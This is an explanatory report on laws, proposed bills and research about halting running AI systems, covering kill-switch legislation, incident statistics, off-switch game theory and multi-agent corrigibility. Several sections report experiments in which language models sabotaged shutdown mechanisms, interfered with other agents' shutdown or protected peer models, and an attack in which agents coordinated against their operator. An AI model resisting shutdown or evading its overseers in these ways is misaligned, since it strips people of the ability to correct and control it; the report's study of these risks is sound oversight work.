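Perez examined 40 laws, executive orders, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Perez counted a provision if it was binding and did at least one of three things: gave a public authority power to order a halt, gave a private party a duty to stop, or required a system to be built with the capacity to halt. Only seven had such a provision. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act.

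Of the seven, only the EU Act, the older of the two Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or to someone's use of it. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or withholding new models in some circumstances, but do not provide for halting a model that is already running.

Thirteen of the survey's 40 entries are US state laws on companion chatbots and similar services, none of which qualified. Counting them as a single entry would raise the qualifying share from seven in 40, about a sixth, to seven in 28, a quarter. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operational condition. Public authorities therefore have somewhat more power to stop AI than the survey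 suggests, though mostly in fields where regulators already licensed the machinery.

None of the three kinds of provision is an entitlement to demand a stop. The next table lists the public powers and private duties in the main laws.

| Law | What public authorities may do | What companies must do | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Order a system or a general-purpose model off the market | Providers of high-risk systems build in a way to halt them; deployers suspend use | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a breach of the rules |
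| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Require an emergency shutdown | Comply unless they have good cause not to | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Require suspension or recall | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Order a service suspended | Providers stop generating and transmitting illegal content | Illegal content, then refusal to correct it or serious circumstances |
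| China, human-like AI rules (2026) | Order a service stopped | Providers limit functions or stop the service | A major security threat, or refusal to make corrections |

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives private firms both the ability to stop a system and the main duty to do so. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button for a person whom the deployer appoints. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the button or order anyone to press it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so neither article applies before December 2027.

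National authorities can act on the product instead. Under Article 79, when a risky system breaks the rules, they require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and restrict or withdraw it themselves if the operator fails to act. Under Article 82, when a high-risk system follows the rules but is still dangerous, the authority must require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk. Article 83 covers persistent formal faults, such as missing documentation. If one country's measure against a rule-breaking system proves justified, every member state must restrict that system. For a dangerous system that follows the rules, the Commission only decides whether the national measure was justified and may propose others.

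Perez concludes that these powers are not connected to the stop button, which seems right. But they can still stop a running system, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the use of a system that deployers already have. Fifteen working days is three weeks, which is too slow when the purchasing agents needed only ten minutes. The timing is also odd because, according to Perez, Articles 82 and 83 apply from August 2026, so for 16 months authorities could order a high-risk system out of service before its provider had to build a way to halt it in a safe state.

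Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to the model an agent runs on. It is poorly targeted for a case like the purchasing agents, because withdrawing a model would also stop everything else that ran on it.

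#### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korean law has the opposite gap. Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown, but the Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend that they build the function. An official may therefore order a company to use a function it never had to install, and the company could plausibly cite this as good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body to exercise it.

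Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, doesn't close the gap. The Minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to combining a company's duty to act with a regulator's power to intervene. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to act and lets the authorities require suspension or recall, whether or not the company has already acted. Article 35 gives systems that were running before the law took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. During that time, the authority can request that a system be suspended or shut down if it finds a risk of serious harm. For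 newer systems, Article 12 requires an incident first.

The Chinese provisions are mainly about controlling information. The 2023 rules are triggered by illegal content. The 2026 rules, which cover services that interact with people in a human-like way, go further. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep records. Neither set of rules is aimed at software that only buys stock from wholesalers.

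None of these laws would clearly apply to the 40 orders. The harm is a shortage, with no danger to life, no illegal content and perhaps no single event that anyone would report as a serious incident.

#### The United States

No US law or order written for AI gives officials the power to halt a running system. Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government new models early, and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. A week later, the government used export controls to cut off foreign users from Anthropic's models. The same month, it asked OpenAI to delay a model called GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. A government can thus get a system stopped without a statutory power to order it, but then no statute sets out what evidence the government needs or how a company can appeal.

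### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to find out which element is missing when AI systems do harm. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects public reports of AI systems that have caused harm or nearly done so. Perez took the 1,480 incidents it held in May 2026, used 80 to develop a coding scheme and applied the scheme to the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 of those 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

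In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies or executives ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped it in only 32. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts, is typical of the company withdrawals.

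The 80% partly reflects what the database collects. It records things that went wrong, so it may omit cases where an operator stopped a system before it did damage. It includes near misses, but nobody knows how many go unreported.

The rule for what counts as a stop also seems hard to apply. A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count, so the study records no stop for a security robot that ran into a child in a shopping mall in 2016, though the mall took its robots out of service within days. But the study does record a stop for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. If Uber's suspension counts because it interrupted a continuing danger, the mall's withdrawal would seem to count for the same reason.

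#### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez examined the 972 incidents in which no one stopped the system and found that a stop appeared possible in principle in all of them. In 340 incidents, someone had an available means of stopping the system but did not use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop did not exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology was missing in 126.

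COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. It would have been easy to switch off, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it, despite years of evidence that it was inaccurate and racially biased. The courts that heard challenges let it continue. Technology was missing in a 2016 crash, when a Tesla driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. A real-time cutoff would have needed hazard detection that did not yet exist.

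Whether authority or technology was missing varied with the kind of system and the kind of harm. Perez classed a system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with limited human supervision. Among these systems, authority was missing in five cases and technology in 30. Authority was the missing element for 92% of the economic harms but only 20% of the physical ones.

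The 30 agentic cases do not show that AI agents need better off switches more than better laws. They consist of 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. A car that fails to detect a lorry needs a sensor and a brake, which has little to do with halting programs spread over several firms' servers. Six software agents are too few to support a general claim, and there is no indication that any of them belonged to a system with several owners. The database copy also predates the attack on Hugging Face by two months.

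We can't tell from the figures whether the purchasing agents are more likely to lack shutdown authority or shutdown technology. The harm they cause is economic, which in this study usually goes with missing authority, but they are agentic, which usually goes with missing technology. Perez did not publish a breakdown by both harm type and system type, and 81 of the 120 agentic incidents involved physical harm, so there can't be many economic ones to learn from.

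Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for other systems. Perez leaves open whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that driverless cars, unlike purchasing agents, need permits that a regulator can suspend. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended a permit held by Pony.ai, a self-driving car company.

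#### How far to trust the coding

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident independently. Their codes for what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of the retained incidents, but their codes for whether a stop had been feasible matched in only about 60%, leaving nearly 500 incidents in dispute. Cohen's kappa for feasibility was 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez resolved the disagreements under a preregistered procedure and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

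The two models sometimes made the same mistake, even though they came from rival companies. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. Perez chose these incidents because they were difficult or serious, so five in 24 is not an error rate for the whole study.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less secure. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it. It also depends on a convention of counting harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as missing authority. According to the coding scheme, reliably screening such content beforehand is not technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably count many of the 506 cases as missing technology instead. The analysis by kind of system and harm was also exploratory, and Perez had not registered it as a hypothesis.

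The split is also hard to read as a choice between law and engineering, because the scheme lists only one missing element for each incident. If no technology existed to stop a robot, the scheme does not show whether anyone would have had the authority to use such technology. Some of the 126 technical cases may lack both.

*The Law of Stop* is a single-author preprint, now in its second version, and no one else has repeated its coding yet. Its finding that stops usually come from institutions and seldom from built-in cutoffs is fairly robust, because the gap is wide (209 against 32) and the models agreed more on that question. The 5-to-30 split for agentic systems is best treated as a reason to study software agents more closely.

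### Proposals to create a shutdown right

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the capability for a "full shutdown" of an AI model. The governor vetoed it that September. The most detailed proposal since then is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The details below come from Lieu's text of 13 July.

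The bill would require some AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, and would let the government order them to use it. It covers only companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to make rules requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses certain risks.

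Suspending a pattern of use is the most interesting of these for a system of many agents. A model provider could in principle cut off every agent that was behaving in a certain way, whoever owned it, and leave the rest running. The cloud company can't be this selective because it can only switch off whole machines. Suspension would not cover the 40 orders, though, because it applies only to the risk of a serious incident as the bill defines it, a violation of law, or a breach of the provider's terms.

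Under the July text, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take milder measures, but need not require any of them. These measures are reducing a system's computing power, disabling individual capabilities, slowing the model, and moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, however, lists the first two among the things companies would have to be able to do. If the Secretary decided against the milder measures, companies might have few options between suspending some users and stopping everything.

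#### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include some conduct even if nobody is harmed, such as when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides an action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that hid one trivial action could therefore meet the definition. The purchasing agents would not, because they hid nothing and their orders were worth $192,000.

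The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company carries it out. Homeland Security would have no means of its own to stop the system. The company must also preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

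A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeal court within 60 days of the order. This procedure is reasonable in an emergency, when a delay for argument might defeat the order's purpose. But it gives almost all the standing, in Perez's sense, first to the government and then to the model's operator. The text provides no hearing for the businesses that depend on the model and no compensation for a mistaken order.

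Lieu's bill may not cover the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model the company had not released. The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, as testing in a controlled environment, and the test arguably stopped being controlled once the agents reached the open internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and its requirement that the company offer the system to others would remain an obstacle.

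#### The case for and against

Supporters mainly argue that no law ensures that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or gets out of control, as a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out. Another statement argues that developers who can stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier markets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes the duty as covering AI agents as well as models. The bill's text gives that reading some support because it covers systems that operate autonomously by means of AI, but the bill applies only to certain large companies, so it usually wouldn't cover a retailer's agent program.

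Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues against such a law in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use one quickly against a cyberattack and is more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to treat the legal standard as a target, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety" and discouraging them from competing to do better.

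Thierer's doubt about speed is well founded, at least for attacks of unknown origin. During the four days before anyone traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, the Secretary would not have known which company should receive an order. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June gives some support to the worry about misuse, because the government disclosed no specific finding for it. But that episode also supports the bill, because officials acted without a statute that set triggers for such orders, required a report to Congress or provided a route to court. The bill would do all three, though it would leave the export-control powers unchanged. The argument about a false baseline is weaker. Staufer and colleagues found that some widely used agents have no documented way to stop them, so a minimum requirement might improve on what their makers now offer.

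Another objection is that the switch might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models can anticipate being switched off and try to prevent it, for example by copying themselves or disabling the switch. Perez reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most of the models were more likely to resist when this was one of the system's standing instructions. The situations were contrived, and the rate of resistance was about 16% in a test with realistic, harmless tasks. A legal duty to maintain a stopping capacity should therefore require controls outside the model. The July text requires a "technical capability" but doesn't specify where it must be located.

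#### Rival bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a narrower right. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it to the company. The bill would give the government no power to order its use, which is close to the EU's approach to its stop button. Kennedy argued that without a kill switch, a model able to improve itself might escape human control. Leaving the decision to companies avoids the danger of political misuse, but it relies on them to shut down systems that earn them money.

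On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could extend to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan study committee instead. Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

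The cost and revenue thresholds in the House bill address much of Paul's objection, since they would exclude a small firm's prescription tool. But if the tool ran on a covered model and the Secretary ordered that model shut down, the tool would stop too. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when making rules, and the rules might include measures such as a backup model, but neither guarantees that a pharmacy could keep working.

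The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act on a risk before any incident, which is earlier than the House kill switch bill would allow. But restricting development may do little about agents that customers are already running.

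By late November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in January. Broadband Breakfast also reports an unresolved dispute over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers, such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep state laws offering more protection, and Lieu has said he would reject any bill that prevents states from going beyond the federal standard.

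## Whether agents that can each be stopped form a system that can be stopped

The EU's stop-button requirement and the AI Kill Switch Act each place duties on a company for its own systems. If similar duties covered every firm in the purchasing example, each of the 40 agents could be stopped individually, but the group as a whole might not be. Researchers have approached this problem mainly by asking whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. A corrigible agent lets authorised people correct it or switch it off.

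Corrigibility is different from the capacity to stop an agent. The cloud company can cut the power to a machine whether or not the agent on it is corrigible. Corrigibility matters when an agent could get around a stop, or when people rely on the agent to ask before it acts.

### One agent and one off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that could take some action and a person who can switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and U is negative if the action is harmful. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has only probabilities for U. It has three options:

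- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either approves it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. In general, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is fairly confident it is good.

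The result assumes that the person knows what the action is worth to them and decides accordingly, that asking them has no downside, and that their answer arrives in time. In this example, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act at once when e is above 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should probably not offer the toddler an off switch.

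The robot also has to be uncertain about the action's value. If it were sure the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance of a mistaken veto would make bypassing the switch the better choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by assuming that the person approves an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the person is. Mistakes are more common when little is at stake. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time but an action worth 1 only about 73% of the time. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is normally distributed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and error.

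### Two agents and one manager

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to several agents under one person. The agents choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to act, wait or switch off. The person knows the true value of every outcome but makes the same kind of error as before when choosing among the options the agents leave open. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree in advance about what it will be, and each knows what the others believe.

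An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait with all the other agents off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent expects to gain by changing only its own choice.

Agrawal and colleagues show that individually corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group. In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one marketing manager who can block either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the firm earns 40% of what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 60% of what campaign 2 would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other to lose 0.48. Both estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and the manager's β is 1.

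Each cell of the table shows what agent 1 expects from that combination, followed by what agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent is off, the other waits, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both are on and agent 2 waits, however, agent 1 expects more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39). If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also expects more from launching (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. Both agents expect less from this outcome than if both had waited, but neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

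An agent launches first so that the manager cannot run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

#### How much the manager's mistakes matter

In the model, a single agent waits only if the average value it expects is within σ²/(2β) of zero, where σ is the standard deviation of its estimate. When σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.48 falls just within it.

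Agrawal and colleagues prove that the same test works when the other agent acts, provided the test uses the agent's marginal contribution, which is the difference its own action makes given that the other agent acts. When agent 2 launches, agent 1's launch changes the firm's earnings by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. Agent 1 expects that difference to be 0.96, so it expects its launch to add about 0.38. The variance of this contribution is only 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16, so agent 1 launches.

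The example also works when the agents are further from the limit of 0.5. Suppose each agent expects its own campaign to earn m and the other agent's to lose m. By the same calculation, both launching is an equilibrium for any m above 0.3. When m is between 0.3 and 0.5, each agent is corrigible on its own but the group is not.

However, the failure depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager never erred, neither agent could lose by waiting, because the manager would pick the best outcome available, and the options would always include the outcome the agent would have brought about itself. A manager with β = 1 errs often when the stakes are this small. Giving overseers better information, or fewer decisions each, might therefore protect the corrigibility of groups as well as individual agents.

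The formal definition also counts a group as incorrigible when an agent strictly prefers switching itself off to waiting. That preference may be inefficient, but it would not worry an official who wants the system stopped.

#### When the group still waits

A group of corrigible agents is also corrigible when the agents' effects simply add up. Suppose each campaign had its own budget, so that the firm's earnings were the sum of the two campaigns' earnings. Agent 1's launch would then add the same amount whatever agent 2 did, so agent 1 would face the same choice as it did alone, and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result for any number of agents and for any beliefs with well-defined averages.

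They describe this result as knife-edge, meaning that a slight departure from adding up breaks it. In one of their examples, running two actions together earns a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action then expects 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without asking. An agent that expects only 0.2 would still ask unless the bonus exceeded 0.3. A small interaction therefore seems to break corrigibility only in agents that were already near the limit.

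It is also uncertain how often groups fail. The theorem shows only that some payoffs and beliefs produce a failure. Agrawal and colleagues say that groups usually fail across several kinds of payoff, but the supporting plots are due to appear in an extended version.

For the purchasing agents, the total effect may equal the sum of the individual effects on an ordinary day, when one shop's order for garden chairs makes little difference to another shop. This no longer holds when stock is scarce and each order leaves less for the others, which is also when someone is most likely to want the agents to wait.

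The game doesn't cover the 40 agents directly, because they work for competing retailers and not for one manager with a single payoff. Agrawal and colleagues leave systems with several owners to future work and expect them to be harder. The game also leaves out the risk that competitors buy all the stock while an agent waits for approval. Suppose an order has the earlier values of +10 and −10, and the person who approves it never makes a mistake. If the chance that any stock remains after the wait is k, waiting is worth 6k and ordering at once is worth 2, so an agent should wait only if k is above one third. k may be close to 1 if all the other agents wait, and close to 0 if they all order immediately. The same agents could therefore settle into asking for approval or into ordering at once, depending on what each expects the others to do.

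Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that effects are nearly additive, or rewarding agents for waiting together. They add that communication might help agents agree to wait, but might also let them mislead one another. In the purchasing example, a supplier could reserve stock for an agent while a person considered its order, so that the agent would lose nothing by waiting.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

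An older line of research concerns whether stopping agents changes what they learn through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. An agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruption. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not affect how good its behaviour eventually becomes.

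El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show why making each agent safely interruptible is not enough for a group. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since that keeps both cars moving. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even on a snowy road. Bob's car would learn this even if each car used a method that was safely interruptible on its own.

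Their definition for groups has two parts. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation must not depend on whether anyone is interrupting agents. Whether common learning methods meet the definition depends on what each agent can observe:

- Agents that see everyone's actions can meet it. They can tell that a reward changed because another agent did something different.
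- Agents that see only their own actions can fail it, because they mistake the effects of an interruption for the ordinary results of what they did.
- Agents that see only their own actions can meet it if a signal tells them when anyone has been interrupted and they discard what happened in those steps.

A small game shows how the failure arises. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Agent B has learned to play 1, except that it picks at random in 10% of rounds, so it plays 0 in 5% of rounds. Agent A therefore earns a reward 5% of the time when it plays 0. If an operator forces B to play 1 in half of all rounds, that rate falls to 2.5%. A cannot see the reason for the drop, so it learns a lower value for playing 0, even though the action itself has not changed.

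These results guarantee less than "safely interruptible" might suggest. They protect the learning process, and they assume that an interruption works when it takes effect. They also require agents to ignore some interruptions during training, because an agent that was always interrupted could never try everything. In one schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient, an agent ignores at most 1/log(t) of interruptions after t steps, which is about 14% after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. The schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and Hadfield-Menell's question of whether an agent would bypass a working switch does not arise in it. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that agents could learn to comply faster in practice.

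The theorems cover agents that store a value for each action in a table. Extending them to neural networks, on which language models are built, remains a task for later research. For the purchasing agents, the problem would mainly arise if a developer trained the next version of their model on records of interrupted work. The signal would also be awkward for competitors, since each retailer would have to tell the others whenever it halted an agent.

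### Experiments with language models

Neither line of theory predicts how agents built on language models will behave, but two recent sets of experiments have tested this. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports a study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents based on 17 models interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), eight models that were told about their past dealings with another AI model acted to protect it at rates of up to 99%, without being instructed to.

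Some of the results support the objection that these situations are contrived. According to etailment, interference almost disappeared when the agents had a task unrelated to the shutdown, and fell considerably when the environment presented shutdown as routine. Most agents at work have such a task, and their owners routinely restart them. The 38.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often purchasing agents would interfere with a halt. In Perez's incident records, too, the usual obstacle to stopping a system was a missing or unused stop mechanism, rather than resistance from an agent.

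The 99% needs similar caution because it is the highest rate, not an average. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, tested five of the eight models and confirmed that they protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Two models came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20, and Potter's group also got different results when it tested that model again. In the replication, the models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown, so loyalty among AI systems is unlikely to explain the behavior.

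Other details weaken the objection. In the Stuttgart and Oxford study, the agents had no assignment that a shutdown would have interrupted, so the researchers had given them no obvious reason to interfere. An explicit ban reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Dawn Song, who led the research on peer preservation, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting peers (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up from the same group, reproduces the behaviour in two working agent programs, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, and tests scenarios that name real providers. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown that agents can coordinate against their operator's intention outside a shutdown experiment.

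Interference rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. This is particularly relevant to regulators because an agent assigned to monitor other agents and halt them when something goes wrong is in a similar position. The evidence so far gives more reason to worry about this arrangement than about ordinary agents resisting an outside stop.

### Stops that do not need the agent's cooperation

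A regulator could reply that none of this should matter, because a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers similarly want safety mechanisms that the systems cannot get around, according to *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report.

This reply is largely right about the off-switch game, where the robot's choice matters only because the robot can bypass the switch. If the marketing manager had to release the money for each campaign, neither agent could launch before the manager did so, and the manager could block both regardless of what the agents expected.

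Corrigibility is still useful when agents can be stopped from outside. An agent that waits for approval gives someone the chance to prevent an action, whereas an outside stop may come after several actions have taken effect. In the $288,000 rush described earlier, purchasing agents that waited for approval would have spent nothing without a person's consent.

An outside stop for each agent does not guarantee that the group can be stopped either. Suppose each stop works 99% of the time and failures are independent. All 40 purchasing agents would stop in only about 67% of attempts (0.99⁴⁰), and a group of 1,200 would almost never all stop. A shared fault, such as a control that fails for every agent on one model, could cause several failures at once. How much a failed stop matters depends on the harm. When the 40 agents were buying up scarce stock, blocking any 20 orders was enough, so a few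 failed stops would have done little damage. But if any agent left running could publish a stolen file, every stop would have to work.

A system can keep running even if every stop works, because companies often set up cloud software to restart failed programs automatically. Suppose staff halt two of a system's 40 agents each minute, and the software replaces each one five minutes later. No more than ten agents will ever be halted at once, even though no agent has resisted. To halt all 40 at once, the staff would need to stop them all within five minutes or switch off the restarts first.

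## How to halt a running system safely, and when to restart it

Even if staff stop all 40 purchasing agents and switch off automatic restarts, some orders will already be on their way to suppliers. What happens to those orders depends on where staff interrupt the system, the sequence of steps they follow, and who deals with the unfinished work.

### Six places to interrupt an agent

Perez lists six interruption sites, places where someone can halt a running agent. Different parties usually control these sites, and halting an agent at any one site leaves something behind.

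| Site | What a halt achieves | What remains | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No new output | Requests the agent program has already received and may still carry out | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses one way of acting, such as placing orders | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
| Agent program's server | The program stops running | The model, which still serves other users, and the option of starting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud company |
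| Model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with some tool requests already sent | Model provider |
| Processors | The operator loses access to the chips | Chips bought earlier, because export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The equipment goes dead | Everything the agent has already done on other machines | Utility or data centre |

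No law in Perez's survey covers an agent's servers, processors or power supply. Some researchers have proposed processors that work only while they hold a licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The system would stop unless someone acted to keep it running, so this would work even if nobody noticed a danger in time to order a halt. But a missed renewal would also stop harmless work on the same processors, and deciding whether to renew would still require good evidence.

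The list is not exhaustive. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have hindered their coordination, although each agent could have kept running.

None of these halts undoes what an agent has already done. A sent message is in the recipient's inbox, a payment is in the bank's records, and an order is in the supplier's system, so switching off the sender's machine doesn't change them. Reversing an order requires a further action, such as asking the supplier to cancel it, and the supplier may refuse.

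### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Older machines also differ in the state they are in after a halt. An escalator is the easy case because people can use it as a staircase once it stops. But an abrupt stop can throw riders forward, so engineers provide a slower "glide stop" for ordinary use. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its emergency stop buttons because it feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

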